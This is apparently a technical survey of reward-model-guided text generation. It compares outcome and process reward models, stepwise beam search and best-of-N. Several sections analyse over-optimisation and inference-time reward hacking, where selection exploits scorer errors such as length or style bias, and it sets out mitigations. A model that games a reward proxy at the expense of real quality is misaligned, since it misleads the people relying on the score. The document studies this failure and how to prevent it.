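| Token-level beam search | 54.5% | 57.0% | 2.5 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 57.5% | 61.0% | 3.5 |
| CARDS | 53.0% | 58.5% | 5.5 |
| Best-of-8 | 50.5% | 61.0% | 10.5 |
| Best-of-16 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 2.0 |

With the ordinary ORM, ARGS was 8.5 points worse than no guidance. SP-PRM's retrained scorer recovered most of this loss, but the developer could have avoided all of it by not guiding each token.

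The largest gain, 10.5 points, was in best-of-8, where no partial text is scored. Part of the benefit must therefore come from the additional training itself. The scorer was retrained on about 217,000 pairs cut from mathematical solutions, which probably improved its mathematics as well as its scoring of unfinished work.

The exact size of that gain is doubtful. Strangely, best-of-8 with the ORM did worse than a single unguided answer, while best-of-16 did almost 10 points better. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 problems. On a test that small, chance could easily move a result by several points. But the pattern also appeared with a 3-billion-parameter language model, where best-of-8 gained 6.0 points and chunk-level beam search gained 2.5.

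To separate the two effects, one would train the same ORM further on the same pairs without cutting them, and then use both versions in each search. Xie and colleagues don't report this control. Zhang and colleagues come closer by training existing ORMs on either whole-answer pairs or pairs from their trees. They then measured how often each version chose the better of two finished answers on RewardBench:

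| Starting ORM | As released | After whole-answer pairs | After tree pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 84.4% | 87.7% | 89.4% |
| InternRM | 87.6% | 88.4% | 91.1% |

Further training on whole answers produced 3.3 points of FsfairX's 5.0-point gain, or about two thirds. For InternRM, it produced 0.8 of 3.5 points, less than a quarter. Another table in the paper gives 89.6% for what appears to be the same whole-answer version of InternRM, which would raise that share to more than half. With either figure, training on the tree pairs added something, but comparing the resulting scorer only with the released ORM overstates how much.

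Training on unfinished text didn't improve every result. FsfairX's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 72.8% on test pairs from UltraFeedback, which supplied most of the training prompts. On RewardBench, its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 95.5% on the easier chat questions but rose from 65.1% to 81.1% on the harder ones.

Yu and colleagues isolate the gain from guidance differently. They use the same OVM weights to choose among finished solutions and to guide a beam search, so the scorer's training is identical in both cases.

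| Language model and task | Solutions sampled | Choosing at the end | Guiding the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 20 | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 100 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 20 | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 100 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Game of 24 | 20 | 65.3% | 78.7% |

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A bad first step can make a solution impossible, so early guidance helps a lot. On GSM8K the gain was small, and it disappeared for the stronger model with 100 samples. These figures slightly overstate the gain from guidance, because Yu and colleagues report the best result from several beam sizes.

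Even with this scorer, keeping only one partial solution could lower accuracy. On GSM8K with 20 candidates per step, Llama 2 reached 55.9% this way, compared with 65.5% when choosing at the end. Mistral's accuracy fell much less, to 80.1%.

### When copied labels make the text worse

Xie and colleagues also trained a version of SP-PRM without the reference model's filter and weights, which is essentially Rashid and colleagues' method. GPT-4's ratings were lower for text guided by this version than for text guided by the untouched ORM in 11 of 12 comparisons. In ARGS with the 3-billion-parameter model, the win-or-tie rate fell to 46.0%, so GPT-4 rated the unguided answer higher more than half the time.

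The guided text also became repetitive. Xie and colleagues show a recipe for scrambled eggs with tomatoes that includes "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." The full version of SP-PRM produced a normal recipe for the same prompt. Their diversity measure, which falls when phrases repeat, dropped from 0.88 to 0.78 in token-level beam search with the smaller model. One possible reason is that a scorer trained on many short fragments learns that certain words are common in preferred openings, and a token-by-token search then keeps adding them.

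Rashid and colleagues nevertheless found that plain copied labels beat ARGS. They call their method PARGS. GPT-4 compared the two methods on three tasks, and a separate ORM, trained on whole answers, scored the results:

| Task | PARGS wins | Ties | ARGS wins | PARGS score | ARGS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 73% | 0% | 27% | 2.36 | 1.57 |
| General instructions | 42% | 23% | 35% | 0.21 | 0.01 |
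| HH-RLHF dialogue | 49% | 11% | 40% | −0.88 | −0.97 |

The difference in dialogue scores isn't statistically significant (p = 0.46). Besides using different scorers, the methods choose tokens differently. ARGS always takes the top token, while PARGS draws one at random. When PARGS also took the top token, its dialogue score was −0.97, the same as ARGS's, so sampling may explain much of GPT-4's preference on dialogue. On summaries, PARGS still scored 2.06 without sampling, so the training probably helped on that task.

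The evidence for prefix training is therefore strongest on summaries, where the original post limits what the rest of the text can say. On HH-RLHF, which both groups of researchers used, one group found harm and the other found no clear improvement in the score. The groups used different scorers and language models, so these results don't show whether the filter would have helped PARGS.

Best-of-10 also beat PARGS outside summarisation. It scored 0.17 on dialogue and 1.15 on general instructions, and GPT-4 rated its answers better in just over half of the comparisons on each. But it adds nine times the computation that the language model uses for one answer. PARGS added only about 47% on dialogue, because its scorer was about a twentieth of the language model's size.

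### Guiding general instructions with OpenPRM

OpenPRM offers the most relevant test for general writing, since Zhang and colleagues used it to guide answers sentence by sentence. Their beam search had roughly the same budget as best-of-16. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| Task | Unguided | Best-of-16 | Guided beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 34.6% | 35.8% | 39.9% |
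| IFEval, instructions with checkable requirements | 76.5% | 80.7% | 75.6% |
| MATH500 | 45.6% | 58.8% | 52.8% |
| GPQA | 24.3% | 30.8% | 31.3% |

Guidance was clearly better than best-of-16 on AlpacaEval, including with Mistral-Nemo, whose win rate rose from 48.4% to 53.2%. Llama's unguided win rate in this test is much higher than the 24.47% for the same model in RSD's AlpacaEval experiment, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

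On IFEval, guidance did slightly worse than generating without it. The requirements include writing more than 800 words, and a scorer can't easily tell from one sentence whether the finished article will be long enough. The 150-word letter to a landlord posed the same difficulty. Best-of-16 avoids it because the whole article can be checked.

Zhang and colleagues didn't run the original ORM in the same beam search. It might also have improved the AlpacaEval answers, so the result is stronger evidence for stepwise guidance than for training on trees. However, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.37 for InternRM to 0.05 for OpenPRM, which should help stepwise selection by giving longer sentences less of an unfair advantage.

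### Process and outcome scorers outside mathematics

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether more detailed training labels are always better, using multiple-choice questions from 14 domains, including law, health and philosophy. They compared discriminative and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs. A discriminative scorer returns a number directly, while a generative one writes out its reasons before giving a verdict.

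In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as in earlier work. Across the 14 domains, the two were about equal. The generative ORM was the most reliable of the four, and the generative PRM did worst.

Lee and colleagues give two reasons. First, a PRM has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution. Their discriminative PRM scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. If it wrongly rejected each correct step 5% of the time, independently of the others, it would reject 14% of correct three-step solutions and 40% of correct ten-step ones. Second, it tends to reject solutions in which an error is later corrected, because its training assumes that everything after the first error is wrong.

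The second reason is noisy step labels. People labelled the steps in the mathematics data, but a language model labelled those in the other domains. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped step labels in mathematics, the discriminative PRM performed much worse.

These results come from choosing among finished answers. A search that ranks candidates for the next step doesn't take the minimum over all steps, so a long answer doesn't put a PRM at the same disadvantage. The ORMs also learned from an answer key, which a preference ORM for letters or stories doesn't have. The finding is a good reason to try an ORM for best-of-N outside mathematics, but it is little evidence that the ORM can guide a half-written answer.

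The problem of noisy labels carries over, since labels for paragraphs are likely to be at least as noisy. The generative ORM is more reliable but also slower. It took about 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as the 0.0005 seconds for the discriminative scorers. Calling it after every paragraph would multiply that time.

A mathematical PRM is a poor choice for scoring general text. Zhang and colleagues tested three on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, and the PRMs scored 56.6%, 57.6% and 73.2%. An ORM built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base as the best PRM, but trained on general preferences, scored 84.8%. The PRM from Math-Shepherd got only 39.6% on the safety questions, below chance. RewardBench uses finished answers, but a scorer that can't pick the safer of two complete replies is unlikely to pick the safer of two partial ones.

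### What counts as a good step in writing

In the 2026 work on process rewards for writing, a "correct" step usually means one that a language-model judge rates highly. Xu and colleagues' judge, for example, graded paragraphs on outline fit, coherence and relevance. In *R2-Write*, a good step is a passage of reflection or revision that helps the model plan or improve its draft. These rewards train the writing model but don't directly provide a low-compute scorer for steering another model.

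Coherence and relevance describe the text so far. Fit with the outline also reflects a little of what still has to be written, since the outline covers it. None of the three criteria measures how good the finished document is likely to be, so the grades are closer to correctness labels than to a value function.

That difference had a large effect in the Game of 24. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step "4 − 3 = 1" is correct arithmetic, but the remaining 1, 1 and 2 can't make 24. Yu and colleagues trained a PRM to accept any valid calculation and used it to guide a search that kept one partial solution. This search solved 6.0% of the puzzles, compared with 76.7% when guided by OVM, which had learned from final outcomes. In GSM8K, where correct steps nearly always lead towards the answer, the two kinds of scorer performed about equally well when the search kept several partial solutions.

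Yu and colleagues compared two labels for each step: whether it is valid, and whether it is both valid and helpful for reaching the answer. The labels agreed for 98.6% of steps in GSM8K but only 56.9% in the Game of 24. Writing tasks probably vary just as much. A report with a detailed outline may be closer to GSM8K, because a sound paragraph in the right place usually helps, while a short letter with a word limit or a story that depends on its ending may be closer to the Game of 24.

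Before choosing a scorer, a developer could measure how well the grade of an opening predicts the grade of the finished text for a particular kind of writing. The language model would finish a few hundred openings several times each, and a judge would grade both the openings and the finished texts. If highly graded openings usually lead to highly graded texts, the openings' own grades are adequate training labels. If they often don't, the scorer should learn from the average grade of the texts each opening leads to. This takes more computation but teaches the scorer to recognise openings that tend to lead to poor texts.

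## What happens when selection pushes hard on the score

A reward model's score is a measurable proxy for the quality people want. Over-optimisation happens when selection is so strong that the score keeps rising while the quality stalls or falls. This can happen with any imperfect scorer, including one trained on unfinished text.

### Choosing the top score also chooses error

Suppose each candidate's score is its quality plus an error:

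score = quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate then comes first partly because it is good and partly because its error is favourable. The top scorer among 10 candidates averages 2.18, of which 1.09 is quality and 1.09 is error. Among 100 candidates, the top scorer averages 3.55, and half of that is still error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

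In this case, quality still rises with the number of candidates, but only half as fast as the score. Quality falls if the highest scores come mostly from error. Suppose one reply in 100 triggers a flaw in the scorer and gets a score of 10, although its quality is −2. Selection will pick such a reply from any batch that contains one.

| Candidates | Chance of a flawed reply in the batch | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
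|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.9 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 63% | 7.6 | −0.62 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | −2.00 |

A developer who watched only the score would choose 1,000 candidates, the worst option in the table.

### The same choice at every step

If an answer is split into ten steps, each with its own quality and error, then generating eight candidates per step produces as much text as best-of-8, but the software picks a winner ten times instead of once. The final score is then 4.5 standard deviations above the average for unguided answers, compared with 1.4 for best-of-8. Reaching that score by choosing among complete answers would take more than 100,000 of them. Quality also rises faster, which is why stepwise selection is attractive, but the search reaches text so unusual that the scorer probably saw nothing like it in training.

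A threshold can put much less pressure on the score than picking the best of eight. If 65% of steps pass, roughly the draft model's share of the text in RSD's AlpacaEval test, the passing steps average only 0.57 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.42 for the best of eight. The pressure depends on where the developer sets the threshold. CARDS, for example, sets a high one and keeps redrawing segments.

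Errors in early steps do the most damage, because every later candidate continues the text the search has already kept. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) model a process reward model's score as the true value plus a bias plus random noise, with more noise early in the solution. A search that keeps only one partial solution goes wrong whenever any dead end scores higher than every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer.

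Suppose only one opening is sound, and its value is above each dead end's by two standard deviations of the noise in the scores. At least one dead end will outscore it 18% of the time if there are three dead ends, and 52% of the time if there are 31. Drawing more candidates is therefore harmful when it adds dead ends but no sound openings. Keeping several partial solutions makes this failure rarer, because several dead ends then have to outscore the sound opening at once.

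Beam search can drop the right opening even when the value function has no estimation error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs such an example, in which the search discards every path with one particular first token before it is halfway through. It ends up performing substantially worse than a method that samples in proportion to probability and reward.

### Quality against the number of candidates

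Researchers described this pattern for reward models well before the current work on stepwise guidance. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2023 scaling laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton as showing that proxy rewards rise while true quality degrades. The usual experiment uses a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Researchers train a smaller proxy model on the gold model's preferences, select outputs by their proxy scores, and grade the selected outputs with the gold model.

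Khalaf and colleagues ran this experiment on general instructions from AlpacaFarm. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each prompt, and the proxies had only 44 million parameters. In some runs where 25% of the preference labels in the proxy's training data were wrong, the gold score rose and then fell as N increased. Other proxies disagreed with the gold model from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

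They also proved that, for best-of-N, the expected true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. Quality may rise and then fall, but it may also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise, so the result is weaker than its name, the inevitability of reward hacking, suggests. When the curve does have a peak, a developer can find the best N with a simple search.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report actual accuracies. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions with checkable answers, and a reward model called OASST, trained on human preferences, chose among up to 512 answers:

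| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Two newer Skywork reward models also got worse at large N on GSM8K. The collapse on BigBench-Hard is the most worrying result for open-ended writing, because that task is the furthest from grade-school arithmetic. But all three are reasoning tasks, where one mistake makes an answer wrong. One weak paragraph makes a story only somewhat worse, so its quality may decline more gradually.

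The evidence from fiction is mixed. When Motwani and colleagues trained a language model against a judge with a fixed list of criteria, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Training differs from selection, but it puts similar pressure on the score. In another test, the language model compared its own stories in pairs and returned the one with the most wins. Those stories kept improving as N grew, as judged by GPT-5.2, and the larger model gained more. So quality doesn't necessarily decline within the range of N that is practical for a developer. But pairwise comparison takes a lot of compute, because 16 stories require 120 comparisons.

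### Process reward models have the same problem

The ORM's mismatch with unfinished text worsens over-optimisation but doesn't cause it. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), searches guided by PRMs and by outcome value models both beat repeated sampling when samples were few, but fell behind it on GSM8K and harder problems as the number of samples grew. These scorers were trained to score partial solutions, so a mismatch with unfinished text can't explain why the searches fell behind.

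PRMs also respond to style. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained language models on PRM scores alone. The models reached near-perfect scores, but their accuracy stagnated, and the paper attributes about 43% of the reward gain to stylistic shortcuts.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates ORMs as more resistant to reward hacking than PRMs, which can reward long, empty intermediate steps. But it bases this rating on ORMs that rely on known correct answers. The ORMs used for writing are preference models, which have no such answers, so the rating doesn't show that they are more resistant.

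### The score and the judge in CARDS

The CARDS experiments show how far a guiding score can diverge from other measures. The table gives the results with Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF. For the last column, Li and colleagues rescored the answers with the ORM they had used to guide their Llama model.

| Method | Guiding ORM | GPT-4, out of 10 | Claude 3, out of 10 | Other ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 5.05 | 7.05 | 7.89 | 6.05 |
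| ARGS | 8.85 | 7.57 | 7.92 | 2.05 |
| CARDS | 12.49 | 7.65 | 8.05 | 6.14 |

The guiding score rises by 3.64 from ARGS to CARDS, while GPT-4's rating rises by 0.08. For two answers to the same prompt, a difference of 3.64 would mean a predicted probability of about 97% that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. But the two increases aren't directly comparable, because the guiding score is unbounded and GPT-4's rating is out of 10.

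It is safer to compare changes within each scale. Moving from unguided answers to ARGS raised the guiding score by 3.80 and GPT-4's rating by 0.52. When the guiding score rose another 3.64 points, GPT-4's rating rose less than a sixth as much as before, which is consistent with over-optimisation. But Claude's ratings show the opposite pattern, rising 0.03 with the first increase and 0.13 with the second. Differences this small could also be noise.

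Scores from the ORM that did not guide generation are stronger evidence. On that ORM, CARDS beat unguided answers by only 0.09, while the guiding score rose by 7.44. Most of that rise seems specific to the guiding ORM. With the Llama model, the gain carried over much better. CARDS raised the guiding score from 5.80 to 8.30, and the score from the Mistral model's ORM, which did not guide generation this time, rose from 1.58 to 3.89. Over-optimisation therefore depends on the pairing of language model and scorer as well as on the method.

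GPT-4 is also a proxy for human judgment. Li and colleagues asked it to consider the level of detail, so it may reward the same extra length as an ORM does. Three methods are also too few to show how quality changes as the guiding score rises. A proper test would run CARDS with several score goals and have people, or at least a separate judge, rate the answers at each. Li and colleagues varied the goal but reported only the guiding score and the amount of computation.

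### What step selection can exploit

The best-documented bias is toward length, with longer partial responses tending to score higher. Yu, Wu and Block give an example from finished answers. The problem required calculating half of Sarah's 400 pounds of laundry, but a long, orderly solution calculated half of 100. The reward model ranked this incorrect solution first out of 1,000.

These ORMs could plausibly be biased toward a confident tone, but this is conjecture. If raters tend to prefer answers that sound sure, an ORM will learn to score those answers higher, and a search could then select "Lease the car" over "That depends on how far you drive". The 43% figure for style in PRMs makes this more believable, but it doesn't separate tone from other aspects of style.

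The preference for openings that sound finished is also a conjecture. It follows from the idea that an ORM scores partial text as though the writer had stopped there. If so, repeated selection would favour a concluding paragraph at each step, and the answer would read as a string of conclusions.

The measured evidence of repetition comes from a scorer that differs from an ordinary outcome reward model (ORM). The "Stir stir stir" recipe was produced by a search that chose every token using a scorer trained on copied labels. Ordinary ORMs that guide longer steps may not cause this repetition.

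### How well reward models judge stories

Selection helps only if the reward model's scores carry some correct signal, and for fiction many reward models have little. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three others, so choosing at random finds the preferred story 25% of the time.

| Scorer | Preferred story chosen |
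|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 14.9% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 21.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 31.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 66.3% |
| StoryReward-Qwen, trained on story preferences | 75.0% |

The Skywork model is the ORM from RSD's AlpacaEval experiment. It was barely better than chance on whole stories, so there is no reason to expect it to steer half-written ones well. It did best on stories where fluency decided the preference (36.0%) and worst where characterisation did (26.5%). Two of the scorers did worse than chance, and drawing more candidates would give such a scorer more chances to pass over the best story.

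Existing scorers also did significantly worse when the preferred story was written by a human and the others by language models. A search that relies on these scorers would probably push fiction further towards the usual style of language models.

The labels may favour prompted judges such as GPT-4o, which could share the preferences of the four language models that rated the machine-written stories. People then checked the models' rankings, or made the rankings themselves where the models disagreed strongly. But StoryReward also did well in a test where people ranked 16 stories per prompt. In direct comparisons with other reward models, it selected the worse story less than 30% of the time.

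The scorer in *Rewarding Creativity*, which writes out its reasons before scoring, agreed with human judges on 68% of story pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for choosing once between two drafts, but it leaves a lot of room for error in a search that makes dozens of choices.

### Softer selection

Hard selection always takes the top score. Soft best-of-N draws a candidate at random, with a higher chance for higher scores:

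chance of candidate i = exp(λ · rᵢ) / sum of exp(λ · r) over all candidates

With λ = 1, candidates that score 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0 are selected with probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. With λ = 5, the highest-scoring candidate's probability rises to 92%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the selection rule suits preference ORMs.

*Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) describes both rules for single steps. Under soft selection, drawing more candidates brings the output closer to a fixed distribution that balances the score against staying near the base model. Hard selection has no such limit, so the output keeps moving toward higher scores as N grows. The right λ depends on the spread of the scores. The paper uses 20 with a PRM, as Guided Speculative Inference does. With an ORM, that value would make a candidate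 scoring 0.5 points higher than another about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, which is practically hard selection.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection in an artificial case where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen λ raised the expected true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-N. With their trained proxies, soft selection kept quality from falling below its peak. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, raises λ until higher scores no longer go with higher quality among the selected answers. This requires a sample of true quality ratings, perhaps from an expensive judge.

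Soft selection does little against extreme scoring errors. In the earlier example, where flawed replies score 10, no λ brings the average quality above about 0.06 when there are very many candidates, although plain best-of-10 reached 0.79. HedgeTune avoids this by first converting scores to percentiles, so a flawed reply can't be more than slightly ahead of a good one. With λ = 10 on percentiles from 0 to 1, soft selection picks a flawed reply about 10% of the time and does nearly as well as best-of-10.

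### Staying close to familiar text

A developer can also penalise selection for moving away from what the base model would normally write. Huang and colleagues propose one such method. According to Yu, Wu and Block, it stops quality from falling as N grows, but it usually has trouble beating best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They consider it too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones.

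Their own method penalises answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on atypical ones, and the software subtracts that error from the score:

adjusted score = r − λ · (prediction error)²

At N = 512, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K, from 8.5% to 10.1% on MATH-500 and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Using the penalty without the reward model's scores did better still on MATH-500 (11.9%) and BigBench-Hard (22.1%), so the scores were lowering accuracy on those two benchmarks.

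Applied to writing, the penalty could select for the most ordinary story, because original stories are atypical. Stepwise use would also require training the network on partial answers, since otherwise every unfinished text might look unfamiliar.

Joo and Klabjan instead change the search to keep a set of partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, so that one mistaken high score doesn't dominate the search. On mathematics, their method improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

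### Several scorers, and fewer steps

Averaging several scorers reduces the errors they don't share. In the simple model, averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise the quality of the top-scoring candidate out of 100 from 1.77 to 2.24. If all four score long answers too highly, averaging does not reduce that bias. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The CARDS rescoring suggests that two ORMs can disagree enough to make a second one worth running, although a second 7-billion-parameter scorer doubles the compute needed for scoring.

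Longer steps reduce the number of choices. With eight candidates per step, dividing the answer into two steps instead of ten lowers the selection from 4.5 standard deviations to 2.0, which is about the same as choosing among 28 complete answers. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats step length as an adjustable setting, with beam search at one end and best-of-N at the other. The drawback of longer steps is that each one has to go right all at once, and the expected number of attempts can grow exponentially with its length. In some of the earlier experiments, 30-token steps mostly beat single tokens, which may be because there were fewer choices or because the ORM had more complete text to score.

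### Checking the finished answer

A last safeguard is to let the search finish several answers and choose among them at the end. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a version for reasoning problems that selects the most common result among the completed answers. This doesn't work for letters or stories because no two of them match.

For writing tasks, the developer could add one or two unguided answers to the guided ones and have a judge pick. The judge should not be the ORM that guided the search, since it would give high scores to the same errors again. On the Mistral answers, the guiding ORM scores ARGS 3.80 points above unguided text on average, while the other ORM scores it 4.00 points below. GPT-4's judgments agree with the guiding ORM's. The developer could use a few dozen human ratings to decide which of them to trust with the final choice.
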